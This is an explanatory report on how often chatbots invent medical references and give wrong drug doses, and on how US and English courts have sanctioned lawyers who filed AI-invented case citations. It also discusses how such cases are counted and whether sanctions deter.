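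In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested how well models cite papers from memory in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as severe head injuries, strokes and prolonged seizures. On 10 March 2026, they used the paid web versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 with browsing switched off. For each of ten topics, the prompt asked for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later and told the model not to fabricate any.

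Two specialists then looked up all 300 references in PubMed, Google Scholar and other databases, without knowing which model had produced which. They scored each reference from 0 to 3 and agreed on 286 of them before settling the rest by discussion. Each model supplied 100 references, so the percentages below are also counts:

| Score | Meaning | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
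| 0 | Fully accurate | 31% | 77% | 27% |
| 1 | Minor error, such as a typo in an author's name or a page number | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Major error: wrong title, author, journal or year | 17% | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | No such publication | 27% | 8% | 50% |

Overall, 55% of the references contained an error and 28.3% were wholly invented. The scale separates models that a simple error rate would rank together. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had almost the same share of faulty references, but more than a third of GPT-5.3's faults were minor, while about two thirds of Grok-4's were inventions. The evidence that Grok-4 invents more than GPT-5.3 is weak, however, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once Seifi and Seyfi allowed for errors clustering within a session. DeepSeek-V3's lead over both models remained significant after that adjustment.

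The prompt may have raised the rates by requiring exactly ten recent papers. A model that could recall only four had to break either that instruction or the instruction not to fabricate.

The models invented clinical trials, meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and guideline updates. The guideline updates are the most relevant to false attributions, because a specialist society or similar body normally issues them. Seifi and Seyfi do not count these separately, so their audit shows that models invent them but not how often.

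They also checked the references' identifiers, which are usually DOIs, permanent codes that lead to a publication's web page. Of the 85 invented references, 46 had no identifier and 36 had one that was wrong or broken. The other three had an identifier that led to a real publication, so a reader who only clicked the link would have thought the reference was sound.

### Asking for guidelines directly

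Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested references closer to institutions' own documents. They chose 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, each based on a paper that had "guideline" in its title and at least 100 citations. On three consecutive days, they asked six chatbots for papers on guidelines for each topic. The chatbots were three versions of ChatGPT (4.0, 4.1, and 4.1 with web search) and three of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, and 2.5 Pro with web search). The researchers checked all 1,947 references against PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

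ChatGPT-4.1 with web search, the best of the six chatbots, correctly returned the guideline paper behind the question in only 58.7% of attempts. About half of the references it gave were accurate. These questions should have been easy, because widely cited guidelines also appear in books and on websites. The answers also changed from day to day. Depending on the chatbot, the original guideline paper appeared on all three days for only 4% to 20% of topics.

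Wholly false references were much less common than faulty ones, making up 1% to 22% of ChatGPT's references and 0% to 26% of Gemini's, depending on the version and the day. Many of the other faults were wrong details in references to real papers. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit, which is enough to lead to a different paper. This fits the earlier expectation that wrong locators would be common even when the document is real. Some references named people who had written other works listed on the same page, and a few gave the authors' organisation instead of their names. Pastucha and colleagues did not check what the guidelines recommend.

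The audit in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) looked mainly at the advice itself. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions each to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated half the 250 answers problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers had worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may overstate how common bad answers are.

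The researchers scored references separately, on 25 questions per chatbot, so the 50% figure is not a rate of false attribution. According to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, the chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, with a median completeness score of 40%. A real reference with missing details also counts as incomplete, so this score does not mean that 60% were invented. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

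### Why the audits disagree

None of Grok 4's references, about 183 in all, were fabricated in Sidhu and colleagues' test, but half were in Seifi and Seyfi's. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* (De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the same month as Seifi and Seyfi's, helps explain the difference. The researchers used the free versions of four chatbots without logging in, as a casual user might. On 24 and 25 March 2026, they asked in Italian for literature reviews citing ten articles each, on the toxicity of aflatoxins (poisons made by moulds), hospital sanitation and vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). They ran each request three times.

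The chatbots returned 190 of the 360 articles requested, and 128 of those were correct in every detail. This time Grok did best, with 71 of its 82 articles fully correct and none wholly invented. In one run it cited only articles published in 2026, which strongly suggests it was searching the web.

The four audits compare as follows, with ranges running from the best result to the worst:

| Audit | Web search | Any error in the reference | No such publication |
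|---|---|---|---|
| Sidhu and colleagues | Not reported | Not counted | 0–34% (includes irrelevant references) |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Off | 23–73% | 8–50% |
| Pastucha and colleagues | On for two of six chatbots | 43–90% (includes missing details) | 0–26% |
| De Caro and colleagues | Left to the chatbot | 13–100% | 0–40% |

Web search probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Pastucha and colleagues found that both versions with search did better than all four without it. Medical results were also better with search in HalluHard, which used a much stricter test. But search does not guarantee sound references. Perplexity is built around search, yet in De Caro and colleagues' test, 8 of the 27 articles it returned did not exist, and most of its results were not scientific articles.

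Paying for a chatbot seems to matter less. The Royal College of Surgeons of England suggests that the most reliable information may be available only from premium tools, because the more advanced models tended to give better references. Among the chatbots Sidhu and colleagues tested, Grok 4 did much better than Grok 3, but DeepSeek's DeepThink mode did worse than R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google offered free at the time, gave no hallucinated references. Seifi and Seyfi paid for all three chatbots they tested and still found that 28.3% of references were invented. Where a paid version does better, this may be because it searches more often or spends longer on the answer.

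The topic also matters, though the evidence for this is weaker. In Seifi and Seyfi's audit, 6.7% of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were invented, compared with 50% on multimodal monitoring, which combines several measurements of the injured brain. Seifi and Seyfi attributed the difference to the first topic having large, famous trials, which the second lacks. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only 30 references. Pastucha and colleagues found a clear link between a guideline's citation count and accuracy only for ChatGPT-4.0, the oldest version of ChatGPT they tested. However, all the guidelines in their study were well known, so they could learn little about obscure ones.

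The audits also define errors differently, which matters here as it did for Niimi's references. Dang, Melfi and Gary, in *Evaluating the accuracy of large language models in pulmonary medicine scientific writing* (2025), asked an earlier Gemini for 50 references on lung disease. Of these, 98% had an error somewhere, but only 40% had a wrong title. The kind of source accepted also matters. Sidhu and colleagues accepted any relevant web page, while the other audits required journal articles. De Caro and colleagues excluded guidelines and institutional reports, the documents that matter most for false attributions.

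Some of the disagreement between audits is due to chance. In De Caro and colleagues' first two runs on HPV vaccination, ChatGPT gave 12 fully correct articles. In the third run, it gave one, and nearly all the rest were fabricated. Auditors who asked the question only once could have reported either result.

Sidhu and colleagues' results are the closest guide for a patient who asks a common question and gets linked sources. If the chatbot searches, those sources will usually exist. De Caro and colleagues' test is closer to what happens when someone asks a free chatbot for a reading list. In that test, 12% of the articles did not exist and a third had at least one error. Seifi and Seyfi's 28.3% comes from models working without search. Most people no longer use the leading chatbots that way, but it still happens when search is off or a chatbot does not use it. The BMJ Group figures come from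 early-2025 chatbots under pressure and are a poor guide to ordinary use in late 2026. Even the March 2026 tests are now several model releases old, so today's rates are probably lower.

### Wrong doses

Doses are harder to audit than references because experts often disagree about the right one. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) chose a particularly difficult case, antibiotic doses for patients whose kidneys have failed. The kidneys clear these drugs from the blood, so the dose depends on how much kidney function is left and how fast a dialysis machine removes the drugs. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much cefepime, one of the two drugs they tested, can poison the nervous system.

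Between July and September 2025, six investigators each put three invented cases to six chatbots, using the free versions except where two of them had a subscription to Microsoft Copilot. The patients were an adult with failing kidneys who was not on dialysis, and two children on continuous dialysis. Before the test, the team had reviewed the literature and agreed on suitable doses. They compared the chatbots' answers both with this consensus and with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. They also checked whether the sources cited in each answer were real:

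| Chatbot | Agreement with the team's consensus | Agreement with Lexicomp | Answers citing sources | Checkable answers whose sources were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 69% | 14 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 15 of 18 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 6 of 18 | 5 of 6 |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 14 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
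| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 3 |

Only 2 of the 70 answers with checkable sources cited invented ones, but average agreement with the consensus on doses was only 63%. ChatGPT's sources were all real, but its doses matched the consensus only half the time. Checking that a reference exists therefore does little to protect a patient from a wrong dose.

Some of the errors were large. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for an adult who was producing no urine. In one run, Claude used a series of equations to calculate a dose of meropenem, the other antibiotic, for a 10 kg child and arrived at 320 to 400 mg a day. The consensus range of 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day would give this child 800 to 1,200 mg. When the same investigator asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the highest daily dose was on average 469% above the lowest.

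These percentages come from only three cases, all deliberately hard, in a study that Hambrick and colleagues call exploratory. Claude scored 69% against the consensus but 28% against Lexicomp, so the two authorities must have differed on some doses. The study counted an answer that gave no dose as a disagreement, the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Claude was the only chatbot that acknowledged its uncertainty in every answer.

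Chatbots have done better on questions that a published guideline covers. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with the IDF-DAR guideline, which the International Diabetes Federation issues with a partner organisation for people with diabetes who fast during Ramadan. The test covered managing medicines in general, not only doses. Of 276 answers, 77% fully followed the guideline, 12% partly followed it, and 11% either conflicted with it or gave unsafe advice, which is still a high rate for advice that people may follow at home.

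Chatbots did much worse at planning intravenous nutrition for critically ill patients, a task that requires getting many quantities right at once. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* (2026) reported median accuracy over ten cases of 57.7% for ChatGPT, 43.9% for Gemini and 38.5% for Perplexity. Copilot declined to write a plan for any of the ten patients.

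Older tests of single drugs give higher figures than Hambrick and colleagues' average. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes one study in which ChatGPT-4's dose recommendations were about 84% accurate. In another, on drug safety in kidney disease, its classifications agreed with Micromedex, a commercial drug reference, 81.4% of the time. ChatGPT-4 is older than every chatbot in the 2025 kidney test, so harder questions are a more likely explanation for the difference than worse models.

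A chatbot can base a dose on a written protocol instead of memory. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* (2026) tested a model that used a hospital's protocol for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney. In simulated cases, the model's recommendations closely followed the protocol, and better instructions substantially reduced the serious errors that remained.

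### Wrong doses credited to a named body

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a chatbot credits a wrong dose to a named institution. Hambrick and colleagues counted wrong doses and invented sources separately, but did not count answers that claimed a particular body recommended the wrong dose. The Ramadan study counted answers that conflicted with a guideline, whether or not they cited it. Wrong doses and invented sources can each occur without the other, so multiplying their rates would not give the rate of wrong doses credited to a named institution.

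In the clearest documented case, from 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University tested the free version of ChatGPT on real questions sent to their drug information service. One question was how to convert a spinal dose of baclofen, a drug for muscle spasms, into an oral dose. According to *ChatGPT struggles to answer medical questions, new research finds* (2023), a CNN report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, ChatGPT gave a single conversion rate and cited guidance from two medical organisations. Neither publishes an official conversion rate, and the pharmacists could find no scientifically established one.

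ChatGPT then mixed up its units in a worked example, making the oral dose 1,000 times too small. Sara Grossman, one of the researchers, warned that a patient given that dose could suffer withdrawal, with hallucinations and seizures. The unit error might have made a careful pharmacist suspicious, but the two organisations' names could have led the pharmacist to think the conversion rate was settled.

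In the Long Island test, ChatGPT answered 10 of 39 medication questions satisfactorily, according to *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication‐related questions* by Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan. Only five of the questions were about dosage. Eight answers included references, and all eight contained fabricated ones. These figures should not be applied to current chatbots, most of which cited only real sources in Hambrick and colleagues' much harder test two years later.

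PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023) adds that the pharmacists started with 45 questions and dropped six because there was too little literature to answer them. Dropping them was reasonable in a test of accuracy, but a test of false attributions needs such questions, and its checkers would not have to decide the best dose.

That makes the missing measurement easier in one respect than an ordinary dose audit. Hambrick and colleagues needed kidney specialists, pharmacologists and pharmacists to agree on the literature before they could judge whether a dose was right, but a checker can establish whether the NHS recommends it from the relevant NHS page as it stood on the day of the test. The check is possible only when the chatbot names a source. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025), a test on drug questions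 in Thai, Copilot cited the NHS and Drugs.com among its sources, while ChatGPT and Gemini cited nothing. All three did poorly on medicines for children. A count of false references would have found none in the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, even where those answers were wrong.

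## Invented rulings in court filings and how courts have punished them

Courts provide the most detailed public record of false attributions, because judges who find an invented ruling often explain in writing what was wrong and how they responded. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts decide cases partly by following earlier rulings, called precedents. A higher court's precedent binds the courts below it and may persuade other courts. A lawyer who cites a precedent is telling the judge what another court decided.

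A case citation shows where to find a ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), Mata and Avianca are the parties. The ruling starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the third series of the *Federal Supplement*, which publishes decisions of federal trial courts. The parentheses contain the court, the Southern District of New York, and the year. A lawyer who cites an invented case in this form credits a real court with a decision it never made. Inventing a quotation from a real ruling, or reporting the opposite outcome, also misstates what the court decided.

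### The first well-known case

*Mata* became famous for its invented rulings. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca for a personal injury, and the airline replied that the two-year limit for such claims had passed. Charlotin reports in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They cited several rulings that did not exist. According to *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), they attributed these rulings to four federal appeals courts, one federal trial court and the appeals courts of four states.

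One of the invented rulings was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the citation for *Varghese* led to a different case, and that the lawyers' brief listed a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case, confirmed that the ruling was fake.

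When the trial judge, P. Kevin Castel, asked for copies of the rulings, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found bad faith because they had avoided the truth and misled him after he questioned the cases. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named on an invented opinion.

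The passenger also lost the claim, which Castel dismissed as too late. Rodriguez argues that the lawyers could have made a credible case from real authorities, because the appeals court for New York had not settled whether anything could pause the two-year limit.

*Large Legal Fictions*, published in 2024 by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, was the first systematic test of how models answer specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as which court decided a case or whether a judge dissented. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. The models did better on Supreme Court rulings than on those of trial courts, which fits the earlier expectation that errors are more likely for rare documents than for famous ones. They also tended to accept false premises, for example by explaining a dissent that no judge had written. The models answered without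 any research tool, and all of them are now obsolete.

### The legal grounds for a sanction

US federal trial courts usually base sanctions on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel held in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and most courts now agree that citing one breaks the rule even if the lawyer believed it was real.

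An opposing party that moves for sanctions must first give the offender 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and a lawyer who does so avoids sanctions under that motion. Judges who act on their own initiative don't have to offer this grace period, but some must meet a higher standard. Rodriguez explains that most federal appeals courts ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have behaved this way. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires actual bad faith.

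In the Second Circuit, whether a lawyer is sanctioned can depend on whether the opposing side files a formal motion. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer filed a motion with three invented cases that came from the client, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. The lawyer had assumed that another attorney had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness but concluded that it was not bad faith, and so imposed no sanction. If the opposing side had raised the problem in a formal motion, the judge would have applied the ordinary test of reasonableness to the same conduct.

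Courts can also use a federal statute to charge a lawyer for the extra costs of needlessly multiplying proceedings. They have an inherent power, independent of any particular rule, to punish abuse of the judicial process. Appeals courts have their own rules on frivolous appeals (Rule 38) and on lawyers' conduct (Rule 46).

### Three federal appeals in 2026

Early in 2026, judges on three federal appeals courts found invented citations in briefs and ordered the lawyers to explain them.

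| Case | Errors | Lawyers' response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (Tenth Circuit, 9 February) | 7 invented cases, plus quotations and claims wrongly credited to real ones | Admitted using ChatGPT without checking the results | $1,000 and a referral for discipline |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 18 February) | 16 invented quotations and 5 other misstatements | Blamed public legal databases, then admitted some use of AI | $2,500 |
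| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Sixth Circuit, 13 March) | More than 24 fake or misrepresented citations | Did not seriously answer the court's questions | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the opponents' legal fees and double costs |

Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit sanctioned Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself in a racial discrimination suit against an airline, after she failed to confirm that any of the cases she cited existed. She told the court that she had not meant to misrepresent the law. But the court applied Rule 38 with an objective test, which asks whether the conduct showed intentional or reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties, and it found her failure to check the cases reckless. The judges said they appreciated her candour, and she had already taken a course on the ethics of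 using AI.

The inventions in *Fletcher* were harder to spot because almost all of them were made-up quotations attributed to real rulings. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, attributed six of the 16 to the US Supreme Court and seven to the Fifth Circuit, which would be reading her brief. She also told the judges that one of their earlier rulings had reversed a sanction, when the ruling had upheld it.

Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges looked up the case summaries on the sites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. They did not believe her, and sanctioned her under Rule 46(c), for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, and under their inherent power. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming answer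 would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

The third case arose from a dispute over a town's fireworks show. Judge John K. Bush (2026) gave the Sixth Circuit's decision on two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. The court had asked them who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. They replied by alleging a "vast conspiracy" (eDiscovery Today, *Vast Conspiracy Accusations Lead to Severe Sanctions in AI Hallucinations Case*, 2026). According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the judges held that legal privilege did not excuse the lawyers from answering these questions. The judges treated the fake citations as misconduct in arguing the appeal, under Rule 38, and justified the heavy penalty partly by the lawyers' defiance and earlier discipline for lack of candour.

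The Sixth Circuit made no express finding in *Whiting* that AI had produced the citations, because the lawyers never explained themselves. A researcher who counts the case as a model's error is therefore making an inference. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court thought the source did not matter, since a lawyer must personally read every case cited.

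The penalties in the table rise as the lawyers' answers become less candid, but the number of errors rises too, so these three cases cannot show how much of the difference is due to candour. Larger collections of cases support the judges' statements that candour matters. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set the starting point, while delay, concealment and blaming others often affected how severe the consequences became. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. The court added that they might have received lighter sanctions if their first correction had included disclosure and an apology, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

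Leniency sometimes also depends on the judges. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which the majority responded to a brief with invented citations by reminding the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented, counting "an astonishing number" of errors and pointing out that the court had recently sanctioned other lawyers for the same thing.

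### A government lawyer's brief

In December 2025, Rudy Renfer, then an assistant US attorney in North Carolina, was defending the Department of Defense in a lawsuit over which medicines its health programme covers. He filed a brief that attributed false quotations and holdings to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court above the trial court hearing the case. He also cited page 296 of a ruling that ends on page 295. The plaintiff reported the errors, and the judge confirmed them by reading the rulings.

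According to the judge in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, Renfer first called the errors clerical and said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. At a hearing in March 2026, he read out an apology that still did not mention AI. When the judge took him through the false quotations one by one, he finally said that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used an AI tool to catch up. The judge did not believe that he had panicked, because the deadline had been more than a week away.

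Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers used the court's inherent power rather than Rule 11 because Rule 11 requires legal arguments to have support in existing law, and Renfer's did. He held that filing invented quotations was still an abuse of the judicial process.

Judge Numbers found by clear and convincing evidence that Renfer had acted knowingly, reasoning that a lawyer who files an AI draft without checking it is responsible for a foreseeable result. Renfer's public office and lack of candour counted against him. In his favour, he had already lost his job, which Numbers considered a heavier financial loss than the usual fines. The sanction was a public reprimand. In another order issued on the day of Renfer's hearing, a court in the same district let a public defender file a corrected memorandum after she reported, without prompting, that hers contained invented cases.

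### Dividing the blame

When several lawyers work on a case, judges have to decide who should have caught the error. In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney in Pennsylvania gave two lawyers different sanctions for their roles in submitting at least eight invented citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson to others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In *Fletcher*, Hersh was the only lawyer who had signed the brief, and she alone paid. The two lawyers in *Whiting* received equal fines.

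Some judges now also criticise opposing lawyers for failing to notice invented citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the court fined one lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not reported them. A Minnesota judge objected to being left as "the last line of defense". Penalising lawyers whose own filings are accurate is controversial, but it gives them more reason to check their opponents' citations, and they are usually the first people with both the motive and the expertise to do so.

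### England and Wales

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister cited five nonexistent rulings in a homeless man's claim against a council, and the council's lawyers could not find them. In the second, a claim for about £90 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on the client's legal research.

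The court used its inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it. It referred the lawyers to their professional regulators and listed other possible responses, including a public warning, costs orders, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It said the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. It also warned that guidance on AI was not enough without steps to make lawyers follow it.

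Errors continued after that warning. In autumn 2026 a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, understood that the precedent came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use a chatbot, and a ban on chatbots would not have prevented the error.

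Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Not all of the 25 cases involve invented law; in one, for example, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional victim statement.

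Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 entries from across the United Kingdom since early 2025, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Nearly half of the entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes such as tax appeals. Many people appear in these tribunals without a lawyer.

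### When judges rely on invented authorities

An invented ruling does the most damage to the legal record when a judge adopts it. US trial judges often ask one side to draft the order they will sign, so false citations in the draft can easily end up in an official decision.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman in Georgia asked a court to reopen her divorce. The judge refused, and the order, drafted by her husband's lawyer, relied on two nonexistent cases. On appeal, the lawyer defended the order with a brief containing 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

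In March 2026, a California appeals court ruled in a dispute between two former partners over custody of their dog. The woman's lawyer had cited two invented cases, the man's lawyer had drafted an order that cited them as real, and the trial judge had adopted it, all without checking the citations. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the cases, but held that the man could not complain about the error because his own lawyer had written the order.

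Other judges have come close to accepting invented rulings. Judge Michael Wilner wrote in 2025 that the authorities cited in one brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up and found that they did not exist. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer cited an invented New York ruling that would have let an injured person without wage records claim compensation based on the minimum wage. Rodriguez points out that accepting it would have contradicted settled New York law, which requires reasonable proof of lost earnings. When the appeals court asked for a copy, the lawyer could not produce one.

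In these examples a lawyer introduced the error, but judges and their staff use AI too. Charlotin lists a January 2026 decision from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, recording the AI user as a judge and the errors as four fabricated authorities. When a court publishes an order that cites an invented case, later readers will see a real judge treating the case as law, and will discover the error only if they look for the case itself.

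### Counting the cases

The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who started his database in April 2025. The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The last figure comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The October figure comes from Vaquill, which downloaded the data and found that 1,492 of the cases, or 68%, were in the United States. Of those, it counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The US share is partly due to court information being easier to obtain there, according to Charlotin.

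Charlotin lists decisions in which a court discussed AI use and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Not all of these decisions imposed sanctions. Of the 50 listed for 13 to 26 January 2026, 18 led to a warning, sometimes with a further order, and only four led to a fine or an order to pay costs. Another 12 have no recorded outcome.

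The database also contains some mistakes. For a 2025 study, Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, used it to compile 117 US cases involving lawyers. It removed three because two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate. Errors on that scale would hardly affect the total.

The choice of what to count affects the totals more. For *Mata* alone, Elrod gives seven nonexistent cases and Rodriguez nine. Charlotin's entry records ten items of fabricated case law and describes "at least six" rulings. A Canadian count gives separate totals for nonexistent cases and decisions, with 211 cases in 111 decisions, or nearly two per decision.

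None of these totals is an error rate. The number of listed decisions is the product of four quantities:

listed decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an invention × share detected × share of those that reach a listed written decision

Researchers can see only the number of listed decisions, which can rise even when the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers and litigants make 100,000 AI-assisted filings in a year, 2% contain an invention, courts or opponents detect half of those, and a fifth of the detected ones lead to a listed decision. The total is 200 listed decisions. If the next year brings 200,000 filings, only 1% contain an invention, detection rises to 75%, and a fifth of the detected ones still lead to a listed decision, the total is 300.

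AI use has probably spread rapidly among lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection of invented citations has probably also improved as judges have grown suspicious and opponents have started checking. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, which found at least two invented citations in a Kansas case where the court had not established whether there were any.

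A bad citation may never appear in a written decision if the lawyer withdraws the filing during Rule 11's 21-day grace period, the case settles before anyone checks the citations, or the judge ignores it without comment. The database therefore cannot be used to measure how often legal AI tools make errors. The tool is also usually unknown. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed it only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

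### Whether sanctions deter

Rodriguez argues that sanctions have failed. He applies a standard theory of deterrence, in which punishment works if it is certain, severe and swift. In the federal cases he collected, most of them from 2025, the fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and the number of cases kept rising. Some judges agree, including a federal judge in Indiana who wrote in 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

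The rising count is weak evidence that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, since wider use of AI would raise it even if sanctions had made each lawyer more careful. A fall in the count would not prove that sanctions work either, because it could also have other causes. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

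Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the November data imply about 1,630 cases decided by 17 May. The database listed only 1,455 then, so Charlotin must have added about 175 later. The first and third quarters differ by only 86 cases. Charlotin has had time to add some of the late third-quarter decisions, and the decline may be real, but it is too early to be sure of its size.

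Individual lawyers provide more direct evidence that warnings do not stop everyone. In June 2025, eight months before *Fletcher*, a Texas judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case and warned that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. The lawyer in the Indiana case had filed invented citations on three occasions. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer cited 23 fake cases, many of them after learning of the problem. These examples cannot show how many lawyers a warning did stop, because those lawyers do not appear in the records again.

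A typical fine may do little by itself to deter lawyers from filing unchecked AI drafts. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, which include fee awards as well as fines. If one unchecked draft in 200 led to such a penalty (a guess for illustration), the average cost would be $15 a draft, far less than the value of the hours saved. At the same rate, even the largest figure in the data, $110,204.38, would average only $551 a draft. Lawyers also risk their reputations and jobs, as Renfer's case shows, and those losses may deter them more than the money. Because the average cost also depends on how often lawyers are caught, raising the chance of detection could matter as much as raising the fines.

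Rodriguez proposes changing Rule 11 to apply an objective standard everywhere, make it easier for opponents to recover their costs, and exclude invented authorities from the grace period. The first two changes would make penalties more consistent and compensate the people who check citations. The third is harder to defend. Rodriguez expects it to bring inventions to the court's attention sooner, but it would also remove a reason to correct them promptly, which judges otherwise reward. The rule's history is another reason for caution. In 1983 rule-makers made sanctions compulsory for every violation, but they reversed this ten years later after critics complained that it discouraged novel arguments.

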